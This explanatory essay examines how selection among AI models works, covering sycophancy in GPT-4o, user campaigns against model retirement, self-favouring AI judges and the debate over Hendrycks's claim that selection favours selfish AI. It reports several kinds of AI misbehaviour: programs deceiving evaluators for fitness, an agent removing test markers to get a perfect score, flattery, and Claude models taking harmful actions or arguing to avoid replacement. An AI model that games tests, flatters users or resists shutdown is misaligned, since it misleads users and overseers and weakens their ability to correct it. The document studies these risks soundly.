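High fitness is good for people only if the fittest programs are also useful to them. In Harris's model, each program's usefulness varies at random around an average that depends on its fitness. If that average changes smoothly with fitness and has limits, the expected usefulness of the population converges to whatever is typical at maximum fitness, which could still be low. If harm has no limit, convergence offers little protection, because one program among billions could cause a catastrophe that outweighs everything else.

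He then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who judge the program:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

A program's capability and its skill at deception each affect only the same trait in its successors, and its fitness is the sum of what the two traits contribute. Under the locking condition, fitness converges to its maximum, which requires the maximum of both traits. Deception therefore still adds fitness when capability is perfect. If perfect capability is worth 8 and the best deception is worth 3, a perfectly capable program has a fitness of 8 if it is honest and 11 if it is deceptive. A locked line of the deceptive programs gains on a locked line of the honest ones by a factor of 24 in ten generations.

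This conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that deception increases fitness and does not reduce capability. If evaluators caught most deceptive programs and cut their computing power, deceptive strategies would have lower fitness than honesty, and the same theorem would predict honest programs. If deception took effort away from a program's work, the program might not be able to reach both maxima. The proof is best read as a warning about rewarding apparent usefulness, and it does not establish how much deception increases fitness.

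Harris tentatively recommends limiting fitness and basing it on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. Programs then couldn't gain computing power by charming an evaluator, though he accepts that they might still exploit flaws in the test. Lo and Zhao recount such a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a descendant got a perfect score on an automatic test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on. Many of the qualities people want from an assistant, such as tact and good judgment, are also hard to score without asking people.

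Harris's model leaves out much of what happens among real AI systems. Its programs don't communicate, compete strategically, form coalitions or adjust to what people or other programs do. It also excludes merging and the partial reuse of old code, both common in practice. The equations track expected amounts, so they ignore chance events, such as a promising program in a finite population disappearing before anyone copies it. People currently choose parent models, design most changes and adjust their criteria as they go, so the results describe a possible future better than they describe Hugging Face today.

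### Faster adaptation, including towards the wrong target

Harris's main results concern where evolution ends up. Lo and Zhao study how fast it gets there, and they compare selection with learning and deliberate search. In their model of choices between two actions, a lineage grows fastest if the fraction $f$ of its members choosing the first action equals the probability $p$ that this action succeeds. Otherwise its expected logarithmic growth per generation falls short of the best possible by

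$$R_p(f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

This shortfall, which they call growth regret, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, like the measure of mismatch between a student and a teacher. For small errors, it grows with the square of the error, so being twice as far from the best behaviour makes the shortfall about four times as large.

In their main example, $p$ suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and everyone else still behaves in the old one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt:

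- In Darwinian adaptation, behaviour stays fixed within each lineage, and the better-adapted lineage slowly takes over.
- In Lamarckian adaptation, the other lineage also learns and passes on what it has learned, closing 10% of the remaining gap in each generation.
- In agent-directed adaptation, that lineage also searches. In each generation it tries one or more variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before.

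They ran 200,000 simulations to find how many generations each process needed, on average, to reduce the population's growth regret.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Selection is slow here because the better-adapted lineage starts out rare and grows only about 8% faster per generation. Making it ten times rarer at the start adds roughly 28 generations. Learning avoids this delay, but when it closes only 1% of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to reduce regret to 1%, longer than the Darwinian population takes.

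The longest recorded lines of descent on Hugging Face have roughly 40 generations, far fewer than the Darwinian figure of 145. Selection among models could still be much faster than in this example, because some models have more than a thousand recorded derivatives while most have none. The trait could also start out more common than one in 10,000.

In the Price equation, learning and search count as transmission because they change what a lineage passes on. As learning makes the two lineages more alike, the covariance between behaviour and fitness shrinks, so selection has less effect on the behaviour. Developers who train hard towards a good target can therefore make selection among their models almost irrelevant to that behaviour.

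Learning and search can also move a lineage quickly towards the wrong target. Lo and Zhao replace the evaluator with one that prefers a different behaviour, $\tilde p$, and let learning and search both aim for it. The lineage approaches $\tilde p$ exactly as fast as it would have approached the right answer, and trying more variants still speeds up the approach. Its measured performance keeps improving, but its true regret ends at $R_p(\tilde p)$, which is above zero.

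Suppose the evaluator gives its highest score to 0.7 when the best behaviour is 0.6. A lineage that starts at 0.4 first moves towards 0.6, and its true regret falls from 0.081 towards zero. It then continues to 0.7, and its regret rises to 0.023, even though its score improves the whole way. More search would only have moved it past 0.6 sooner.

Selection can eventually correct the error, because it acts on actual reproduction and not on the evaluator's scores. The population's true regret shrinks at a long-run rate of $2R_p(\tilde p)$ per generation, so smaller errors do less damage but take longer to correct. For an evaluator that prefers 0.7, true regret halves about every 15 generations, whereas the lineage's distance from the evaluator's target, measured as regret, halves in less than one. For an evaluator that prefers 0.61, true regret is tiny but takes about 1,650 generations to halve.

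The correction also requires a lineage that already behaves well and is unaffected by the faulty evaluator. If every developer trains on the same flawed benchmark, there may be no such lineage. And if customers and other developers choose models by their benchmark scores, selection will favor the same error that training rewards.

Lo and Zhao chose their numbers for illustration and didn't estimate them from real systems. Their learners always move towards the target, their evaluator's judgment never changes, and improved systems don't become better at improving themselves. They expect that this kind of self-improvement would speed adaptation further, and they call for independent evaluation that can keep up with it.

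### What researchers have measured

For real models, the parts of these theories that depend on records are in better shape than the parts that depend on behaviour.

| Quantity | Evidence from real models |
|---|---|
| Number of derivatives per parent | Counted on Hugging Face, with many missing links |
| Average change from parent to derivative | Measured for licences, tasks and languages, and for refusals in a few models |
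| Slope of derivatives' behaviour on parents' behaviour | Apparently unmeasured across many base models |
| Covariance between behaviour and number of derivatives | Apparently unmeasured |
| Lineage exponent | Approximated only by descendants' test scores in experimental coding agents |
| Probability of leaving a locked copy | Unmeasured |
| Fitness gained by deceiving evaluators | Unmeasured |
| Speed of learning and reach of search | Assumed by Lo and Zhao |

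Experimental populations like Gilestro's don't fill these gaps, because the researchers set the strength of selection. The records behind *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* could in principle supply both terms of Price's equation for licences, since they include the licences of each recorded parent and its children. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* provides a precedent for the full calculation, using Price's equation to compare the strength of selection in a system where people modify one another's work.

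For a behaviour such as flattery, researchers would have to test a few hundred parent models and a sample of their derivatives with the same questions. Luck would be a serious problem, because a few models have most of the derivatives. Suppose flattery scores among 100 models have a standard deviation of 0.2, and ten of them, picked at random, have equal numbers of derivatives while the rest have none. The selection term would typically be about 0.06 above or below zero, even though nobody had chosen a model for its flattery. Gardner's remedy is to use expected fitness, averaged over everything that might have happened, instead of the number of offspring a parent happened to leave. Because AI history has happened only once, researchers would have to estimate that average from many separate groups of models, or from experiments in which developers choose between parents that differ in a single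 trait.

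## Which traits make people keep, copy and build on a model?

How many derivatives a model has depends on many separate decisions. Before anyone can build on a model, its developer has to choose it over other candidates and release it, and somebody has to keep it available. A behavior that helps a model at one of these stages can get it rejected or withdrawn at another.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

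| Decision | Who makes it | Usual grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a checkpoint or candidate | The developer's researchers | Test scores, reward signals |
| Release | The company | Safety tests, expert trials, the reactions of a few users |
| Ranking | Benchmark designers, voters, AI judges | Correct answers or preferred ones |
| Adoption | Outside developers and firms that repackage models | Licence, size, price, quality |
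| Continued use | Users, and the company that sets the default | Quality, manner, habit, access |
| Retirement | The company | Number of users, running costs, safety |

Developers usually make the first two decisions privately, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes them for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Researchers test many small changes to the training separately and combine the promising ones into a single candidate. The candidate then goes through automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests, and long conversations with in-house experts, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". If it does well, OpenAI gives it to a small share of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings and usage with those of users who still have the old version. GPT-4o had five major updates of this kind in its first year.

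Public rankings can add another round of selection before release. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would be about two standard deviations above the average. So a developer who picks the top scorer selects partly for luck and partly for answers that visitors like in a short exchange.

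The effects of these decisions multiply. If a habit makes a candidate 1.5 times as likely to be released but, once released, half as likely to stay in service for a year, a candidate with the habit has 0.75 times the chance of lasting that long as one without it.

### Causes of success and traits carried along

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy in which balls fall through a series of sieves with smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. Sober called this selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because the balls get through due to their size, and a small red ball would get through too.

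Licence and size strongly influence which open-weight models people choose. Lambert and Brand attribute the popularity of both Llama 3 and Qwen mostly to these two traits, neither of which has anything to do with how a model treats its users. Price may matter less. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Cheaper models are often weaker too, which could hide some of the effect of price. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that when a new model was the first to do some job well, people who adopted it early for that job tended to keep using it, while later adopters left sooner.

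Being the default is probably the biggest advantage a model can have in a chatbot. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o spent 641 days in ChatGPT, 451 of them as the default model. Many of its users had never picked it from a list.

Biologists have a way of putting Sober's distinction into numbers. Let $w$ be relative fitness, $z_1$ how much a model flatters and $z_2$ how permissive its licence is, with both traits scaled to have a variance of 1. Suppose that

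$$w = 1 + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + e$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure the effect of each trait with the other held fixed, and $e$ is everything else. If $e$ is unrelated to flattery, the selection term in Price's equation for flattery is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,z_1) = \beta_1 + \beta_2\operatorname{Cov}(z_1,z_2)$$

Suppose flattery has no effect on anyone's choice, so $\beta_1 = 0$, and a permissive licence has an effect of 0.5. Suppose also that the two traits correlate at 0.6, because the companies with permissive licences also happen to train flattering models. The selection term for flattery is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Flattery spreads only because it is correlated with permissive licences, and it would stop spreading if those companies changed their training and kept their licences.

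The method works only if the equation includes every cause of success that is correlated with flattery. It's hard to be sure of that with public records, partly because some causes, such as fame, are difficult to measure. Experiments avoid the problem by assigning the trait at random. Researchers have run more of these experiments on sycophancy than on any other trait that helps models persist.

### Sycophancy and the update of April 2025

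*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises earlier work that traces sycophancy at least partly to training on human ratings, because people tend to rate agreeable answers higher. OpenAI ran into this on a large scale with an update to GPT-4o that included, among other changes, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which OpenAI believes had been keeping sycophancy in check.

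The candidate did well on the automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and rolled the new version out on 24 and 25 April. It praised people's doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

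User ratings therefore favoured sycophancy twice, first when the model was trained on them by gradient descent and again when OpenAI decided whether to release it. Sycophancy helped the most sycophantic version pass its A/B test, but also led OpenAI to withdraw it within days of releasing it to everyone. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, so a similar model should be less likely to get through. Milder flattery could still pass if the tests miss it and users like it.

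Experiments support the idea that people return to models that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, people chatted live with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. According to the 2025 version of the paper, sycophancy raised people's stated likelihood of using the model again by 0.51 points on the rating scale, and also raised their trust in the model and their ratings of its answers' quality. It made people 1.06 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the conflict they had described.

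Because the researchers decided which model was sycophantic, neither price nor fame can explain the difference. This is about as close as anyone has come to showing selection for sycophancy, though people who say they would return may not do so.

Some kinds of sycophancy put people off. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots that researchers had made more or less sycophantic, and they easily noticed the difference. Their intention to use a bot was practically unrelated to how sycophantic it seemed overall, but they were less inclined to use a bot they found obsequious (a correlation of about −0.2) and more inclined to use one they found excited and enthusiastic (about 0.3). In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users called ChatGPT's opening compliments irritating and a waste of time, while others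 described a dependence on the model's approval that they compared to addiction.

These findings don't really contradict those of Cheng and colleagues. People seem to like hearing that they are right, as long as it doesn't look like grovelling. If so, selection by users would favour warm, enthusiastic agreement that they don't recognise as flattery, and disfavour crude flattery. This is limited comfort, because crude flattery is easier to catch.

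It is much less clear whether sycophancy makes people dependent over longer periods. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which followed people for three weeks as they discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers kept making them feel good in the moment, but did not make them humbler about their own opinions or more connected to the people around them, and conversations with humans came to seem like more work. By contrast, in a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues (also summarised in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*), the type of chatbot people were assigned made no significant difference. Those who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

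Even if sycophancy makes human company less appealing, it may not give a sycophantic model an advantage over other models. If Heron's flattery makes its users impatient with their friends, they may talk more to chatbots in general, including Plover.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users fighting to keep a particular model. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, and it could talk aloud, laugh at jokes and handle interruptions. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT. Angry users filled a Reddit question session held by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed course within 24 hours. Paying customers could soon select the old model again.

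In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that even after the reprieve, the system might override a user's choice of model and switch to another partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject. Families had begun to sue OpenAI in August, and plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits alleged in November that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations.

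On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It justified the decision by saying that newer models now offered more of the personality people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Protesters disputed what that percentage meant, because free users couldn't select the model and paying users said the system kept moving them to GPT-5. They have a point, because if one user in twenty had a plan that included GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it, though that is still a small minority.

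This time OpenAI didn't give way. On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters, with several hundred paper cranes and printed messages about how GPT-4o had helped them. By 11 October a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, as the Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Some campaigners had moved on to asking for the weights. A coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group wanted OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version under an Apache licence, or at least promise not to delete it. 量子位 found no reply from OpenAI.

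Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but not the version the coalition wanted. The rolling version that matched ChatGPT's went offline on 17 February, and Wu notes that the newest fixed copy dates from November 2024. The original May 2024 copy was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, and OpenAI will shut down the remaining two on 14 January 2027.

### What the protesters said

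Two studies analysed posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, around the time the model was first removed. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories.

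Users also protested the way OpenAI removed the model. Those who wrote about losing their choice were nearly twice as likely as others to talk about rights (28% of posts compared with 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Rights came up in half of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced". The sudden removal of any popular model might therefore have caused some of this anger, even if users had not loved the model.

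Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Only 11% mentioned personal support or a shared working history.

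Neither sample represents ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which posted about ten times each on average. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as the one in dispute, to sort the posts. So far one person has checked its categories of reasons against the majority verdict of five models, on 200 posts. Agreement on the main reasons ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to rank the reasons roughly but not to make fine comparisons.

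GPT-4o's admirers refused to move to a newer model, as attached users do, but many of them denied that GPT-5 was better and called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint with a clinical assessment of several GPT generations and did not find that the models had lost their empathy. The users may have missed something else, such as a familiar tone, or they may have been reacting to the loss of GPT-4o itself.

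Terre, a critic quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, read the protest more harshly. Terre argued that it was a symptom of GPT-4o having become so good at catering to people that they resisted its retirement on its behalf. This is almost exactly the hypothesis that some traits help a model persist, and the protesters' stated reasons make it plausible. Nobody has tested it, because that would require knowing whether the people GPT-4o flattered most were the ones who protested, and only OpenAI has the conversations.

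### What attachment won for GPT-4o

The protest of August 2025 almost certainly kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for longer. OpenAI says it brought the model back after feedback from paying customers who wanted more time to move their work to a newer model and who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The model's final removal came 190 days after the first, a period that makes up about 30% of its total time in ChatGPT. Because OpenAI gave both reasons, it is impossible to say how much of the extension was due to attachment and how much to disrupted work.

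GPT-4o's longer life didn't bring it many descendants. Its weights are secret, so only OpenAI and its customers could make derivatives. Customers could fine-tune the model through OpenAI's service, but they never received the resulting weights. OpenAI shuts down these fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from, so they can't outlive it, as a derivative of Qwen can outlive Qwen.

The campaigners mostly asked for GPT-4o to stay available, and few asked for a release that would let others copy it and build on it. In Wu's data, users demanded access to the model in 11,613 posts and called for long-term preservation or independent use, which includes publishing the weights, in 976. A petition for open weights had drawn 472 signatures by October. Publishing the weights would have led to far more descendants of GPT-4o than another year in ChatGPT, because anyone could then have built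 on the model.

GPT-4o may have influenced its successors in other ways. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company also fine-tunes its models on example answers written by people or by existing models, so some of GPT-4o's text may have been used to train later ones. OpenAI hasn't said whether it was. If the developers only read the complaints and trained new models to be warmer, then the new models didn't inherit their warmth from GPT-4o. People remembered the trait and trained it in again.

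That kind of success can be short-lived. GPT-4o's admirers had helped to shape GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI had also counted GPT-5's lower level of unhealthy emotional reliance as an improvement over GPT-4o. The company was therefore trying to keep the warmth while reducing the dependence, and it isn't obvious that a model can have one without the other.

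### Personas that users carry from model to model

One user in Lai's study wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Few of the protesters described moving to another company's model, probably because they too thought of the companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. Other users thought a persona could be separated from its model and tried to transfer it as text.

The fullest account of them is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong. Lopez looked through about a year of public posts by people with intense attachments to chatbot personas. Typically a user and a persona formed a pair, which Lopez calls a dyad, and the user began posting on the persona's behalf. Some of these posts, called seeds and spores, were meant to spread the persona. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a first-person account of a search through hundreds of Reddit accounts or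 more, also describes people posting for AIs in this way.

Lopez's impression was that the strongest predictors of who got involved were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Surprisingly, romantic role-play with chatbots didn't seem to matter. Those involved ranged from teenagers to grandmothers and from homeless people to successful software developers.

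If this is right, users copied these personas because of how the personas behaved towards them, not because of a licence or a low price. Lopez offered to archive personas for readers who had decided the relationship was unhealthy but still cared about the character, and perhaps to run the personas together in a community if someone paid for it. Attachment could therefore preserve a persona even after its user has given it up.

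But the evidence is one person's reading of public posts. It can't show how common the phenomenon was, because it leaves out people who kept their personas private and nobody knows how many seeds failed. Predictors drawn from what people reveal about themselves online are also unreliable, especially without a comparison group of ordinary heavy users. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a pseudonymous critique, takes the empirical work seriously but disputes two of the essay's central claims.

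Lopez's essay is good evidence that people tried to spread personas and that some of them thought it worked. The biggest gap in the evidence is what effect the seeds had. If a model already leans towards mystical talk, almost any dreamy prompt may bring it out, and the seed itself contributes little. Pasting seeds and equally dreamy texts written by someone else into fresh copies of several models would settle this with little effort.

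### AI judges and their relatives

Because human graders are slow and expensive, developers increasingly leave selection to models, using them to grade benchmark answers, pick training examples and score candidates. If a model used as a judge favours related models, its lineage can benefit.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked models to compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by other models and by people. The models tended to rate their own higher even where human readers saw no difference in quality. They could also identify their own summaries better than chance, with GPT-4 correct 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned models to become better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the favouritism rose and fell with that ability, which suggests recognition partly causes it.

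The bias extends to related models. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained students on one model's outputs, then had either that model or an unrelated one judge the students' answers. Judges favoured their own students, because a student picks up its teacher's style and the teacher favours that style when judging. The researchers warn of the same problem when the judge and the teacher belong to the same model family.

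A small bias adds up if the judge's choices feed the next round of training. Suppose Heron is the judge, and Heron's students and Plover's students start with equal shares of a training set and write equally good answers. If Heron keeps its own students' answers at odds of 55 to 45, and each new set of answers reflects the shares in the last one, its students' share will be 55% after one round and 73% after five. When people choose which answers to train on, their biases compound in the same way, but they have no students of their own to favor.

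How much this matters depends on who picks the judge. A company that grades its models with its own best model may be steering them towards that model's habits without noticing. If rivals all use one popular judge, its style will spread across all their lineages, and no family will gain much on the others. Using judges from several unrelated families should weaken the effect. A judge's preference for its own family's answers can also be hard to distinguish from accurate grading, since a stronger model often does write the better answer.

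### What companies promise retired models

Companies retire models mainly because of what it costs to run them. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. People who want to keep using an old model therefore compete for computing power with users of the next one. OpenAI lets some developers keep a model past its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. Otherwise, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for any model it has released (*Model deprecations*).

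In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of every model that it releases or uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Before a model retires, staff interview it about its development and use, and record any preferences it has about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 responded to its retirement in mostly neutral terms. It asked Anthropic to standardize the interviews and give more help to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

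One reason Anthropic gave for these commitments was that, in fictional tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other way to object. Resistance to replacement has thus contributed to a policy that preserves models. But the policy covers all of them, including those that never resisted, so resisting gives a model no advantage.

Claude Opus 3 is the clearest case so far of one model getting special treatment. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company chose Opus 3 because researchers found it interesting and because many users, including some Anthropic staff, loved its playful and sensitive character. That character clearly helped keep the model available for longer. Anthropic made no such promise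 for other models, and continued access doesn't allow anyone to build on the weights.

Opus 3 had not asked for this in the passages Anthropic published. It wrote that it was "at peace" with its retirement and that it hoped its "spark" would live on in future models. It did say it would like to keep sharing its thoughts, and Anthropic gave it a blog.

Resistance to retirement has had less success. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that older Claude models express a strong aversion to retirement and newer ones much less. Starlight wrote the essay for Anima Labs, a research group that objects to how companies retire models, and the essay suggests that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their maker. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic trained them to be less averse, since it says it tries to teach models to see such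 situations more positively. Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic still retired it on 15 June 2026 after the usual two months' notice.

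## Is this breeding or natural selection?

People make nearly all the decisions about which AI models to keep or retire, much as farmers choose which bulls to breed from. OpenAI decided when to retire GPT-4o, for example, and Anthropic decided to keep Opus 3 available. Two AI researchers, two philosophers and two biologists disagree about whether this human control makes the evolution of AI safe. Their dispute began in 2023 and reached the journal PNAS in 2026.

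### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential future AI systems will probably be selfish. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, is mainly concerned with future agents that act with little supervision.

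The first claim rests on competition. Suppose a company uses an AI system to write advertisements and checks every one. After a year without mistakes it stops checking, and later it gives the system a budget and the power to hire people. A rival that keeps its human reviewers works more slowly and spends more, so it either loses business or does the same. Each company acts sensibly, but together they give up much of their control over what AI systems do, and eventually over what later systems are like.

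Hendrycks then argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions. They will vary, because an army and an advertising firm want different agents. New agents will resemble old ones, which he calls retention. And some designs will spread further than others.

The weak point is retention. Hendrycks counts this condition as met if new systems resemble earlier ones in any way, even if developers train them from scratch and reuse only the architecture or the data. But this resemblance is not enough for heritability. If two companies rebuild their models from scratch on the same public architecture, a difference in how deceptive the old models were may not carry over to the new ones.

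The second claim depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that spreads an organism's or agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends this. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no plan, but it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both. By the same standard, Hendrycks thinks an AI system that takes over somebody's job often behaves selfishly. Heron-Clinic would qualify if it replaced the clerk who used to write the discharge letters, even though it does exactly what the hospital wants. Selfish AI may already be common in this broad sense, but showing that AI systems will deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown takes further argument.

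Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect those traits too. A company will find it harder to switch off a system built into its daily work than one that stands apart. A system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is. And a system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it should win when companies compete on results.

Whether breaking rules pays depends on the numbers. If it earns $g$, the chance of discovery is $d$ and discovery costs $L$, the average gain is

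$$g - dL$$

If breaking the rule brings a gain of 1 and discovery brings a loss of 10, the expected result is +0.5 when the chance of discovery is 5% and −1 when it is 20%. A system that calculated perfectly would break the rule only in the first case, so it would never earn less from its decisions than an honest system. But customers may pay more for a system they can trust not to make the calculation.

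Animals often help each other, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms could make AI systems kind to people. In the standard theory, evolution favours helping a relative if

$$rb > c$$

where $r$ is how closely the two are related, $b$ is the benefit to the relative and $c$ is the cost to the helper. People and AI systems are not relatives, so $r$ is zero and no benefit is large enough. Helping in the hope of a return favour works only while people have something to offer, and Hendrycks expects that to end once AI systems are far more capable than we are. Competition between groups would favour groups of AI systems without any people in them.

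Dogs aren't our kin in this sense either, yet most are gentle with people, because people fed the gentle ones and bred from them. People had something to offer dogs in return for gentleness because they controlled which dogs reproduced. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on people losing control over which AI systems are reproduced, which his critics dispute.

### Dogs, cats and degrees of Darwinism

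Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. He starts from Lewontin's definition, which also covers dog breeding, and reaches a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether evolution occurs, but it greatly affects the result, because breeders often kill dogs that attack people, or at least stop them from breeding.

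By one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates. AI models pass it easily, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, as fighting dogs show. An army could breed AI systems for killing, but what the systems become depends on what their breeders want.

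This comparison uses Godfrey-Smith's framework, which treats populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Boudry and Friederich add the role of intelligent planning, which they consider the most important dimension for AI. Today's models compare with a strongly Darwinian population roughly as follows.

| Feature | Strongly Darwinian population | AI models today |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional small errors | Exact for copied files, but fine-tuning or redesign can change a lot at once |
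| Reasons for success | Mostly the individual's own characteristics | Also licence, brand and being the default |
| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | Also from teachers and rivals' methods |
| New variants | Arise without foresight | Mostly the result of developers' choices |
| Selection | Nobody plans it | People and companies choose |

By most of these measures, AI models are far from the strongly Darwinian end, but a population can be less Darwinian in some respects and still evolve harmful traits. Boudry and Friederich argue, for instance, that selection weakens when companies freely borrow one another's improvements. Yet borrowing also helps a successful trait spread across families of models. If Plover's developer copies the feature that made Heron popular, Heron's lineage loses its advantage, but both lineages now have the feature. Similarly, bacteria acquire resistance to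 antibiotics by copying genes from quite different bacteria, as the biologist Rob Brooks notes in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026).

Foresight is a better reason for optimism. Engineers use it to decide which changes to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think choosing which results to keep matters more, because a breeder can produce tame animals even if the mutations are random.

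But foresight covers only the traits that somebody thinks about. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims at a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which people change a breed simply by favouring certain animals. Boudry and Friederich mention unconscious selection, but build most of their argument on the contrast between foresight and blindness. The sycophantic update that got through OpenAI's release tests fits unconscious selection better than either extreme, because people made every decision but nobody wanted the result.

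Boudry and Friederich answer the related worry that developers don't understand how their models work. They point out that for most of history, farmers bred plants and animals without knowing about genes. The results sometimes surprised them, and some varieties of potato turned poisonous, but none became power-hungry.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition must make a technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer too, though some critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. Regulation helped in both industries. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are opaque.

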